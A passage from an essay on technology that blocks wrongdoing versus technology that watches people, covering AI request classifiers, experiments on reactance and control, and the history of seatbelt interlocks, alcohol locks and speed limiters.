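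Brownsword considered reserving technology for the gravest wrongs, which are the harms people most want to make impossible. But these tend to be rare, so a larger share of the people blocked would be innocent. Suppose a shop screens people buying chemicals, one customer in a million is planning to make a bomb, and the screening is as accurate as the sensor. Among a million customers, it would probably catch the bomb-maker, but it would also refuse about a thousand innocent people, such as gardeners and chemistry teachers, so about 99.9 per cent of its refusals would be wrong.

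When nearly all the people a system blocks are innocent, what happens to them afterwards matters as much as the block. The shop might still be right to refuse all of them, because a bomb can kill many people and a gardener can usually sort out the mistake with a phone call. Sending every name to the police would be much harder to justify.

The shop could make fewer mistakes by finding out more about its customers, such as what else they had bought and what they did for a living. A conditional block usually needs more information of this kind to stop fewer innocent people without missing more offenders, so a designer who wants to spare innocent people has a reason to watch them more closely.

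### Screening requests to an AI

AI companies face a similar choice. A company that wants to stop people from using its model to make a biological weapon could leave the relevant scientific papers out of the material the model learns from. If this worked, the model could not help anyone with the subject, and the company would not have to read anybody's messages. This is a plain barrier, because the company inspects documents instead of customers. It also has a plain barrier's main disadvantage, because a vaccine researcher would lose the same help as a terrorist.

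The method also suits only some kinds of harm. Knowledge about a particular virus may come from a limited set of specialised texts, but fraud mostly requires the ability to write a convincing letter, and a company could not remove that without making the model useless for honest correspondence.

The other approach is to leave the ability in the model and screen requests with a *classifier*, a program that estimates whether a message is dangerous. This is a conditional block, so it may let the vaccine researcher through. But the classifier has to examine everyone's messages to find the few dangerous ones, and those messages can reveal far more than an alcohol sensor detects, such as details of a failing marriage or a tax return. If the screening happens on the company's computers, the company can keep the conversation as well as the classifier's result.

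Dangerous requests are presumably rare, so a classifier has the same problem as the shop. To tell a researcher from a terrorist, it might need to look at earlier conversations, or the company might ask customers to prove who they are and where they work. Either would reduce wrong refusals, but the company would learn more about its customers.

When its classifier flags a request, the company can pass the request to another model, perhaps one that is more cautious or less capable, instead of refusing it. OpenAI began routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model in September 2025, and Anthropic also uses fallback models for some requests. The classifier's mistakes then do less harm, because a person it has misjudged still gets an answer.

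It also makes mistakes harder to notice. A user who is refused knows she has been stopped, but one who gets a worse answer may conclude that the model just isn't very good. A short notice that another model had answered would correct this.

A person who tells a chatbot that she can't cope has done nothing wrong, and the company may switch models to help her. But to do so, it has to infer her state of mind, which is more intimate than measuring how much she has drunk.

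Screening itself also needs supervision. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that checking afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI systems act on their own, which is a reason to prevent harm in advance. But they also say good governance includes looking for failures once safeguards are in place, then making improvements. A company that never examined its classifier's decisions might not discover that it was refusing to answer nurses' questions about overdoses.

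A company can test a classifier with invented messages, much as a mechanic can test a breath sensor with artificial breath. But invented messages are a poorer substitute, because real customers ask about almost everything. The company therefore has a stronger reason than a carmaker to keep examples of real messages.

Customers may not know which company is keeping their messages. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which one company develops a model, others adapt it, and another uses it in its business, but none of them knows everything about the system. When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the bank, the company that built the chatbot or the company that trained the model could be screening her words.

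### Deciding on the device

Blocking harm involves the least watching when a device processes its measurements on the spot and then deletes them. A car's alcohol sensor could compare a reading with a fixed limit, send the starter only a signal to allow or block ignition, and then delete the reading. If the sensor had no wireless connection, nobody could collect readings from it remotely.

This is a stronger protection than Strassburger's promise, because data that never leaves a car can still accumulate inside it, and a mechanic, or a police officer with a warrant, might later read it. But even a sensor that stores nothing can reveal something. If a man's car won't start outside a pub and his friends know about the sensors, they will guess that he has been drinking.

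Drivers would still have to trust the device's makers, because they could not see for themselves that it deleted readings, that it used the legal limit, or that a later update had not given it a connection. Independent engineers could check a sealed sensor more easily than one whose software changed every month. But if a sealed sensor had a fault, every owner would have to take the car to a garage, whereas a manufacturer with remote access could fix all the sensors overnight.

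An override can also reduce privacy. Rich thinks that if using it alerted the police, a sober driver might find the encounter with them worse than being unable to drive. The father with an injured child would probably accept the encounter, but a woman whose sensor had misread her outside a supermarket might prefer to walk home.

Deciding on the user's device what to block is harder for AI services. If a model runs on someone's phone, a classifier can run there too, and the company never has to see the message. If the model runs on the company's computers, the message has to go there anyway, and the customer can only trust the company to delete it.

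A company that deletes all its records cannot notice that it has refused the same customer forty times in a week. For most kinds of request that would hardly matter, but repeated requests for help with a biological weapon might be the best warning anyone gets. A company that wants to prevent the rarest and gravest harms therefore has the strongest reason to keep records, even though almost everyone in them will be innocent.

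## What experiments show about blocked and watched people

Rousseau claimed that people accept obstacles created by things and resent those created by other people. He had no data, but psychologists and economists have since tested related ideas by restricting or monitoring volunteers and recording how they felt and what they did.

Psychologists have two opposing theories about how people respond to losing an option. One is *reactance*, the urge to protect or reclaim a freedom that seems threatened. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. The other theory is *rationalisation*, finding reasons to like whatever one is stuck with. A drunk man whose car won't start might want to drive all the more, or he might tell himself that he would rather take a taxi anyway.

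### Certain bans and uncertain ones

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to work out when people resist a restriction and when they rationalise it. They noted that research on rationalisation mostly concerned things that had already happened or certainly would, while people in reactance experiments could usually get round the restriction. For example, someone denied a record as a gift could still buy it in a shop. They therefore predicted that people would rationalise *absolute* restrictions, meaning complete, certain and permanent ones, and resist the rest.

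In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

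Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the first group, and students who thought it was only likely liked them less. If the three groups were about the same size, the first difference was a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and the second was a little under 0.4. The second difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Students who often drove in the city accounted for most of both effects, and those who rarely drove showed neither.

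A simpler explanation for these results is that a law that is certain to pass may sound like a good one, since nobody seems to oppose it. The second experiment tested this with 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, so both groups got the same hints about whether the ban was a good idea. Those who expected a certain ban at home said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, and those who expected a probable ban said it mattered more. Among those who read about India, the likelihood of the ban made no significant difference. Any real doubt about a ban at home was enough to provoke reactance, and it hardly mattered whether officials had a small or a reasonable chance of voting it down.

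The second experiment supports the first, but both were small, and the same researchers ran them. With about 25 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

More importantly for techno-regulation, these experiments did not prevent anyone from doing anything. The "certain" law was certain to pass, but drivers could still have broken it. Laurin and colleagues count a rule that is hard to enforce as less than absolute. Their theory therefore implies that people would rationalise a reliable alcohol sensor more readily than an ordinary law against drunk driving, but the experiments did not test this.

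If people resent a block more when it is less absolute, that is a problem for anyone who wants blocks to include safeguards. Drivers might resent a sensor more because it had an override, an appeal to a human being or an expiry date. A town that chose its sensors by asking drivers how they felt might end up choosing the version with the fewest safeguards.

However, people do not always accept a restriction because it is certain. Laurin and colleagues doubt that Americans would rationalise a government decision to arrange everyone's marriage. Public anger at the seatbelt lock of the 1970s shows that even a small restriction in every new car can provoke resistance. People may also disagree with the experimenter about what is certain. A driver may, for example, expect Congress to repeal a mandate soon.

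The people who rationalised the phone ban did so by caring less about using their phones. As Berlin warned, people who come to want less may feel freer without gaining any options.

### After a ban begins

Laurin later studied real restrictions in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), which reports three field studies, one of them preregistered (she put her plans on record beforehand). People in San Francisco rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it took effect than while they were expecting it, and people in Ontario did the same with a smoking restriction. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, opinions of politicians also improved once those politicians became the status quo.

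According to Laurin, people twist their perceptions to feel better about what has happened. They may instead learn from experience, for example that carrying a refillable bottle is less trouble than they had feared. The speed of the change favours her explanation, because people had little time to learn. But outside a laboratory, other things that affect perceptions can change on the same day as the law.

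The effect also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court protected them in *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes shifted less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage. The effect seems to depend partly on people's own needs.

These findings make it risky to judge a block by surveying people before and after its introduction. Approval would probably rise in a town that installed alcohol sensors, but it might rise just as much if the town installed an AI that watched the roads. If one town already had sensors and another was still debating cameras, a survey might seem to show that people preferred sensors when they had only got used to them.

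### Restrictions that escape attention

Silent prevention goes further than anything in these studies, because the person does not know they are being prevented from doing something. The closest evidence comes from *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), in which the researchers varied whether they drew people's attention to a policy's restrictiveness. People reacted favourably to the policy when the researchers did not draw attention to the restriction, and also when they did but left people with less mental capacity to think about it.

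This suggests that resentment takes some attention and effort. A rule that people scarcely notice may cause little resentment, even if it removes an option they would have missed. That helps explain why a silent block could leave people feeling free. But these participants knew there was a policy, while a driver with a secret sensor does not know even that. If she finds out years later, she may be angry about both the sensor and the secrecy.

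The same finding suggests that telling people about a restriction can upset them. A car that displays "alcohol detected" draws the driver's attention to the restriction just when he wants to drive, so he may feel less free than a driver whose car displays no message. But a driver who gets no message could also become angry if he spends an hour trying to start the car.

AI services that block requests face a similar choice. An open refusal draws attention to the restriction, and it is seldom final, because the user can reword her request or try another company's model. On Laurin's account, both should encourage reactance. Quietly switching her to a weaker model would not draw attention to the restriction, and she might not try to get round it because she would not see it. A partial answer could fall between the two, especially if it gave her most of what she wanted. These are only predictions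 from research on laws and organisations' policies. A conversation with software may feel different, because the software can give reasons and the user can argue with it.

### The hidden costs of control

Economists have studied people who actually lose options. In 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment in which one person, the agent, chose how much effort to make for another, the principal. More effort left the agent worse off and the principal better off. Before the agent chose, the principal could rule out the lowest levels of effort. This resembles a plain barrier more closely than Laurin's experiments do, because the agent then could not choose less than the minimum.

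A selfish agent will do more if the principal sets a minimum. But some agents would have done more than the minimum anyway, and they may take offence and do less. Suppose half the agents would freely give 0 units of effort and the other half would give 30, so the average is 15. The principal sets a minimum of 10, and the selfish agents give 10. If the generous agents also drop to 10, the average falls to 10. If they drop only to 25, the average rises to 17.5. The effort lost from the generous agents is a *hidden cost of control* in both cases, but control backfires only in the first, where that loss is larger than the selfish agents' increase.

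Falk and Kosfeld found that control reduced effort, which they explained as a response to distrust. A principal who sets a minimum seems to tell the agent that he expects the worst of her. If he could have set one but did not, he shows trust, and the agent may reward it.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the experiment's low and medium levels of control with three samples of students, totaling 364 people. An early version of their paper, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), reports results that "largely conflict" with the original. Agents held back some effort when principals controlled them, but usually not much. Results in the published version (2012) also show that this loss is not always large enough to cancel what the principal gains. People seem to resent having their worst options removed, but it is much less certain that removing them does more harm than good.

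The students also filled in Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. Their answers did not follow the same pattern as their behaviour in the game. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how they would react to a sensor they have never used.

Later researchers have found conditions that strengthen or weaken people's negative reactions to control. Schnedler and Vadovic found that these reactions disappeared when people saw the monitoring as legitimate. Riener and Wiederhold found that even weak monitoring reduced effort when the two people had social ties, perhaps because distrust hurts more from a friend. Herz and Zihlmann found the worst reactions among workers who were already motivated to do the job well.

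That last result gives some support to Brownsword's worry about replacing conscience with design, because the people most likely to take offence may be those who needed no control. An offended driver could not retaliate against an alcohol sensor by driving drunk, but he might take less care over dangers it cannot detect, such as exhaustion. There is some evidence of this kind of shift in workplaces, where people have improved at what their employers monitored and got worse at other things. This problem is probably small for alcohol sensors, since most people think it legitimate to stop drunk driving and putting a sensor in every car singles nobody out. It could be greater in a town that used technology to enforce dozens of minor rules.

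### Control by a person or by a program

If distrust causes the hidden costs, people should mind control less when nobody in particular has decided to control them. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, tested this online with 244 pairs of participants, nearly all students. In each pair, the agent had 90 seconds to move up to 50 sliders to the middle of their scales with a mouse. Each correctly placed slider earned both the agent and the principal 12 points, worth six euro cents.

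In each of five rounds, an agent could be required to reach a minimum score to be paid. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. Agents who fell short of a required minimum earned nothing for the round, but the principal still received the points. In some pairs the principal decided whether to impose the minimum, and in the others an algorithm decided for the principal. The algorithm chose at random, but the participants did not know that.

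Agents placed about 2.4 more sliders when a human principal imposed the minimum, compared with an average of about 28. Performance hardly changed when the algorithm imposed it. The researchers, following Falk and Kosfeld, had predicted that control would reduce performance. How high the minimum was set made no significant difference.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers had planned to analyse the first round first, and in that round control had no detectable effect on performance. The difference appeared only when they combined all five rounds, and even then the gap between the effects of human and algorithmic control was not quite statistically significant. Controlled agents also performed about equally well whether a human or an algorithm imposed the control. Because the human principals chose when to use control, the agents they controlled may have differed from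 those they left alone.

Human control lowered agents' stated motivation while their measured performance went up. On a five-point scale, agents with human principals rated their motivation at 3.39 under control and 4.01 without it. Agents with the algorithm gave nearly the same ratings in both cases, 3.81 under control and 3.83 without it.

Agents also rated how benevolent the decision to control them was on a scale from 0 to 100, giving human principals 51.3 on average and the algorithm 58.0. This fits Rousseau's claim, but the gap is small, and agents thought control was less fair than no control whether a human or the algorithm imposed it. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are better treated as ideas to test in future experiments.

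After the five rounds, each agent received 100 points and could send some to the principal. The experimenters tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal then decided how much to return. Agents who had been controlled were less likely to send anything. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no sign that it mattered whether a person or the algorithm had imposed the control. Letting a program decide whether to control people may therefore make the control less insulting without protecting their trust in whoever benefits from it.

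### Being watched by a person or by a program

The experiments on watching were less favourable to software. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments comparing people who thought a human was monitoring them with people who thought an AI was.

In the first, 107 Americans recalled one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and another when an AI had. They rated their autonomy lower under the AI (2.81 out of 7) than under the person (3.32), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They also reported a stronger wish to resist the AI, for example by criticising the monitoring or trying to game it. But participants chose which memories to describe, and the occasions may have differed in more than who or what did the monitoring.

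In the second experiment, 157 students met on Zoom and invented themes for an amusement park while being monitored. After three minutes they received a message saying that they were not producing enough ideas. It came either from a research assistant or from "AI Technology Feed", an account the researchers had set up. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. Those who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.07 ideas on average, against 8.37 for those monitored by a person. About 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group.

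But the human assistant had left the online room and come back to speak, while the AI account had stayed throughout and sent a written message. The third experiment, with 117 participants, removed these differences. Autonomy was 3.91 under the supposed AI and 4.61 under the person, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The AI group again had fewer ideas, an average of 6.18 against 7.74. Seven of the 60 people in the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 in the other group.

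The students in the third experiment had the same task and received the same kind of written message, so the difference in how free they felt probably came from what they believed about the watcher. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect a human to understand their circumstances and fear that a program will misread them. They quote a student who tries "to become like a mannequin" during exams monitored by software. Drivers might sit just as still if they feared that an AI would mistake a glance at a child in the back seat for drunkenness.

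Statistically, reduced autonomy could account for the extra criticism in the third experiment but not for the smaller number of ideas. The students may have come up with fewer ideas because they found the AI's messages distracting.

In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected 0.3 standard deviations less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. When the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, the difference was not significant. They also expected more autonomy overall when the purpose was development.

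Raveendhran and Fast (2021) proposed that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is observing them, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments. The fourth experiment helps to reconcile these findings. A person who wants advice about her own habits may be glad that no colleague will see her results, but if her job depends on them, she may want someone who can listen to an explanation. A camera that warned a tired driver would be more like the first case, and one that could stop his car would be more like the second.

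Misunderstanding may also matter outside the laboratory. Software also monitors online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet. What happens to the context of their work is central to how they respond, according to *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025). The paper uses three rounds of survey answers from 435 European workers. Surveys like this cover real jobs, unlike Schlund and Zitek's experiments, but they are worse at separating the effect of monitoring from everything else about the work.

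None of Schlund and Zitek's experiments included unwatched participants, so they cannot show how much watching itself reduces autonomy. Research on electronic monitoring at work comes closer to answering this. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses, which combine many studies: König (2025), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and Siegel and colleagues (2022). None found that automated monitoring consistently improved performance, but they found that it increased stress. Few of the underlying studies followed workers over long periods, so it is hard to know whether the stress fades.

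Monitoring at work also differs from monitoring by an AI that looks for drunk drivers. An employer usually wants to know how well everybody is doing, so even a good worker always has something to gain or lose. A sober driver would have much less to worry about if the AI were accurate and nobody used its recordings for anything else. If it made frequent mistakes, or if her employer could see the recordings, her situation would be more like a call-centre worker's.

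### Why the results differ

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether people resent limits and whether they prefer dealing with people or machines. Some of this conflict comes from comparing different situations.

| Experiment | What people faced | Could they still do what the rule discouraged? | Who was visibly responsible? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurin and colleagues (2012) | News of a law | Yes, by breaking it | The government | Attitudes |
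| Falk and Kosfeld, and the repetitions | A minimum level of effort | No | The person who would benefit | Effort chosen |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | A minimum score for payment | Yes, but without pay | That person, or an algorithm acting for them | Performance, trust and motivation |
| Schlund and Zitek | Monitoring and evaluation | Yes | A person or an AI | Felt autonomy, resistance and performance |

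Laurin's results depend on certainty, but certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Falk and Kosfeld's agents reacted against a minimum that was certain and impossible to evade. Unlike Laurin's students, they knew that one particular person had considered trusting them and decided against it. A speed limit applies to everyone, so it does not suggest that the government distrusts any one driver. Distrust may therefore cause resentment that certainty does not remove. If so, drivers should accept a sensor in every car more readily than one that the police can switch on for selected people.

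People's reactions also depend on how much they value the option they lose. In Laurin's first experiment, a lower speed limit affected the attitudes of people who drove often and had no measurable effect on people who rarely drove. Most people have no wish to drive drunk, so a sensor that worked perfectly might provoke very little feeling. They would care much more about false readings, because almost every driver values being able to drive home sober. Complaints about sensors might therefore be mostly about their mistakes, even in a town where everyone supported the rule.

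The difference between the tasks also helps reconcile the results on software. Counting correctly placed sliders requires no judgement, so the agents in Vienna had little reason to fear that the algorithm would misunderstand them, whereas the students on Zoom thought that an AI was judging their conversation and creativity. By analogy, drivers might not mind a machine that compares a breath sample with a published limit, but might mind one that decides from their faces and steering whether they are fit to drive. If so, a simple conditional block would feel less controlling than watch and stop because of the kind of judgement involved, and a block that relied on a camera would lose that advantage.

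The results also depend on what researchers measure. Schlund and Zitek's autonomy scale measures whether people felt controlled and too closely observed. People subject to a silent block would probably report little of either feeling, but so would people filmed by a secret camera. And since people in the slider experiment reported less motivation while doing more work, it would be unwise to predict a driver's behaviour from his complaints, or to assume he is content because he behaves well.

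### Testing a silent block against a watcher

None of these experiments directly compares a silent block with an AI that watches people and stops them, but a simple experiment could. Volunteers could play a driving game in which cutting across a pavement saves time but endangers pedestrians. Half would be unable to steer onto the pavement. For the other half, an AI would watch and stop the car as soon as it left the road. The researchers would tell only half of each group about the arrangement beforehand, to separate the effect of blocking from the effect of secrecy.

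If the difference in felt freedom were 0.3 standard deviations, as in Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, an experiment with four groups would need about 175 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is about 700 volunteers in total, nearly three times as many as Laurin and colleagues had in their larger experiment.

The researchers would also have to decide when to ask people how free they felt. Volunteers who met the silent block might assume that the game did not allow driving on pavements, and many of the others would never try it. Both groups might say they had felt completely free. The researchers could then tell them about the block, ask again, and ask whether they would agree to have a similar device in their own cars.

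## What happened when vehicles blocked offences

Road vehicles provide a rougher test than the laboratory, but on a much larger scale. Governments have tried to reduce unworn seatbelts, drunk driving, speeding and car theft by blocking the offence, warning people or punishing them afterwards, and researchers have recorded the results. The best-known failure is the American seatbelt interlock of the 1970s.

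### The seatbelt interlock

American law required seatbelts in all new cars from January 1968, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that only 1 to 6 per cent of drivers in cars from the model years 1968 to 1971 wore both the lap belt and the shoulder belt. NHTSA wanted carmakers to install air bags, which protect people without their having to do anything. In the meantime, it tried to get more people to wear their belts. From January 1972, most new cars had a light and a buzzer that stayed on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without fastening the belt. Drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt permanently and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it.

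In cars built after 15 August 1973, the interlock prevented the engine from starting unless the driver sat down first and then either latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. A belt fastened before the driver sat down no longer counted. But the device sensed only the belt's position and could not detect whether it was across the driver's chest.

L. S. Robertson, who worked for a safety institute funded by American insurers, compared cars of different ages at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas.

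| Model year and device | Both belts | Lap belt only | Any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, interlock | 48 per cent | 11 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 7 per cent | 21 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 1972, light and buzzer | Not given | Not given | 25 per cent |
| 1972, no device | Not given | Not given | 23 per cent |

About twice as many drivers wore a belt with the interlock as with the buzzer, and the buzzer made hardly any difference. Shoulder-belt use rose even more, but the 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the shoulder and lap parts, so not all of that rise was due to the interlock.

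Rental cars gave a different result. Before the mandate, Cohen and Brown found that renters wore seat belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no device, about 50 per cent in cars with a buzzer and 56 per cent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. The Transportation Research Board suggests that people are less likely to disable a device in a rented car. If so, a warning may work nearly as well as a block when people leave it switched on.

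Belt use in 1974 cars fell as owners had more time to find the switch. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, reported that across 19 American cities, 64 per cent of drivers and front passengers in these cars wore both belts in February 1974, but only 41 per cent did in November. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, found that the figure had fallen to 35 per cent by June 1975. In 1973 cars it stayed between about 3 and 6 per cent throughout, so the newer cars lost nearly half of their advantage in sixteen months.

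The first survey included telephone interviews with 2,226 owners and drivers of 1974 cars. A third said that somebody had disabled the interlock, most commonly by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13 per cent left it working but got round it at least some of the time by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door, or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Together these groups made up 46 per cent of those interviewed, close to the 49 per cent of front-seat occupants whom observers saw wearing no belt at the end of 1974.

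Of the owners, 59 per cent had an unfavourable impression of the device and 36 per cent a favourable one. Many resented feeling forced to buckle up. Owners also had practical complaints. Fewer than a third rated the shoulder belt comfortable. About one in five had experienced a malfunction, usually a car that wouldn't start even after the driver had fastened the belt, and in about half of those cases nobody had fixed it. The driver also had to buckle up just to let the engine idle.

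Earlier tests had given mixed indications of what would happen. In one set of tests, 82 per cent of people who seldom or never wore belts approved of the interlock and wanted it in their next car. In the rental test, however, a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a device in their own car, and a third of owners later reported that someone had disconnected theirs.

According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. On 27 October 1974, a new law prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA replaced the interlock and the longer buzzer with a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers observed car renters leaving Phoenix airport and found that 13.1 per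 cent of those with the new reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder.

The interlock does not seem to have left drivers with much of a habit of wearing seat belts. Robertson reported in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* that two-thirds of drivers in 1976 cars wore no belt, with similar results for 1974 and 1975 cars, many of which originally had the device.

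The interlock's effect on injuries is also uncertain. Researchers collected data on 5,138 drivers and front passengers in crashes serious enough for the car to need towing. Severe injuries were less common among people who wore both belts, but occupants of 1974 cars as a whole fared little better than those of 1973 cars. One possible reason is that people who refuse to wear belts also tend to speed, drink and crash more often, so the interlock may have done the least to increase belt use among the drivers who most needed belts.

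### Belt laws and the police

Ten years after Congress ended the mandate, New York became the first state to require people to wear seatbelts. By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. According to the Transportation Research Board, observed belt use rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 62 per cent in 1992 and 75 per cent in 2002. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives 91.3 per cent for adults in front seats.

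Many Americans disliked the seat belt laws as well as the devices, so they did not simply accept rules they could break and reject devices they could not override. *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* describes a referendum in November 1986 in which voters abolished their state's law by 53 per cent to 47. In a survey that summer, 61 per cent had said they would vote for it. Nebraska's voters repealed theirs in the same month by 561 votes (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). Two years later, a Gallup poll found 54 per cent in favour of a $25 fine for going without a belt and 43 per cent against (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

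Approval of seat-belt laws grew as people became used to them. In the *2003 Motor Vehicle Occupant Safety Survey*, 88 per cent of the public favoured belt laws, though only 65 per cent favoured fines. This fits Laurin's finding that people come to accept restrictions once they are in force, but people had also had nearly twenty years to learn that belts save lives.

Believing that seatbelts saved lives was not enough to make people wear them. In a study commissioned by carmakers in the 1980s and mentioned in the Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 86 per cent of Americans held that belief but only 41 per cent used seatbelts. Enforcement mattered too. In 2002, belt use was 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69 per cent in the others. It was also about six percentage points higher where the fine and court costs came to at least $30. Many people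 who now buckle up without thinking may have started doing so to avoid a ticket, the kind of prudential motive that worries Brownsword.

Seat-belt laws had political advantages over the interlock. States passed them one at a time, so opponents could win in Massachusetts and Nebraska without ending the policy everywhere. A driver who objected strongly could go without a belt and risk the fine. The interlock arrived in nearly every new car at once, when most people did not wear belts.

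The comparison is less fair, however, because by the mid-1980s belts were becoming more comfortable and more people understood what they were for. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced people to wear belts, including both belt laws and interlocks. The interlock might also have become popular if it had lasted twenty years.

Air bags eventually provided the automatic protection that the public preferred. An air bag is a little like the flak jacket in Brownsword's thought experiment, because it reduces harm while leaving people free to be careless. But it is a poor substitute for a belt. The Transportation Research Board cites estimates that air bags alone reduce deaths by about 10 per cent, whereas belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45 per cent.

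A more recent experiment suggests that the design of a block matters as well as the principle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested an interlock that stopped drivers from putting the car in gear until they buckled up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80 per cent of participants found it acceptable, but only 32 per cent favoured an interlock that prevented the engine from starting. Sixteen participants said they always wore a belt, but the device blocked all of them at first because they tried to put the car in gear before buckling up.

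### Alcohol locks for convicted drivers

Belt laws and interlocks are hard to compare because they operated a decade apart. Alcohol locks allow a closer comparison, because researchers can study the same convicted drivers while the device is installed and after it is removed.

*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites two meta-analyses showing that offenders reoffend about 64 per cent less while an alcohol interlock is in the car. An older review, *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, gives a range of 50 to 90 per cent. All but one of the evaluations found that the benefit disappears once the interlock is removed, and the older review says that the risk returns to the level of offenders who never had one.

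When courts offer offenders a choice between a lock and a short licence suspension, only about 10 to 20 per cent choose the lock. The rest may expect to keep driving without a licence. The lock itself probably reduced reoffending among those who chose it, because they stopped doing better than other offenders once it was removed. If this small group had simply been more responsible to begin with, the difference should have lasted.

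A driver with an alcohol lock knows why his car won't start each time he fails the test, but these results suggest that, on average, this does not change offenders for long. They don't support Rich's hope that a block might gradually change people's attitudes, at least for these individual offenders.

This finding gives critics of techno-regulation only limited support. If the lock had weakened drivers' consciences, as Brownsword's argument might suggest, they should have behaved worse than other offenders after it was removed, but they behaved about the same. The other offenders had kept their freedom to choose and faced ordinary punishment, often including a suspended licence, and had apparently learned no more from it. Convicted drunk drivers are also an unusual group, and some are dependent on alcohol, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a lifetime of being physically prevented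 from offending would affect the moral development of people who have never driven drunk.

The locks record each time they stop an offender from starting his car, and the more often this happens, the more likely he is to reoffend after the lock is removed. A court could therefore keep the lock in the cars of drivers who fail the test often and remove it from the others. This would respond to Brownsword's point that it eventually becomes clear that a particular offender will not obey. It would also make the lock a form of monitoring, because a failed test in the driver's own garage would count against him.

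Researchers have also looked for effects across whole states. *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes work by Kaufman and colleagues, who linked laws requiring locks for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 15 per cent fewer alcohol-related deaths, or 0.8 fewer per 100,000 people (plausible range 0.1 to 1.5). Teoh and colleagues compared state laws between 2001 and 2019. In states with laws covering all convicted drunk drivers, 26 per cent fewer drivers in fatal crashes were over the limit than in states with no such law. For laws covering only repeat offenders, the reduction was 9 per cent.

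The 26 per cent figure is surprisingly large. If 20 per cent of offenders had a lock, the estimated rate in 2013, and each of them reoffended 64 per cent less, reoffending would fall by about 13 per cent (0.20 × 0.64) and first offences would not fall at all. The laws may have led many more offenders to get locks, or the prospect of a lock may have deterred other drivers. But states that pass strict laws may also differ from the rest in their policing or drinking habits, which could explain some of the reduction.

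None of this shows how well a sensor in every new car would work. Drivers could not avoid the sensor by accepting a suspension, but those who had never driven drunk might be less patient with its mistakes than people who would otherwise lose their licences.

### Warning, resisting or limiting speed

Far more people speed than drive drunk, and many speeders see nothing wrong with it. *Intelligent speed assistance* (ISA) detects the local speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. The mildest version only warns the driver, a supportive version makes the accelerator push back against the driver's foot, and a limiting version keeps the car from going any faster. European researchers have tried all three on public roads. A Dutch trial used a limiter that drivers could not override, while one in Ghent, Belgium, used a resisting pedal.

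British researchers estimated in 2012 how much each design would reduce serious injuries if every vehicle had it. A limiter with no override could reduce them by up to 29 per cent, one with an override by 12 per cent, and a warning by 3 per cent. A limiter with an override would therefore prevent less than half as many serious injuries as one without, but about four times as many as a warning.

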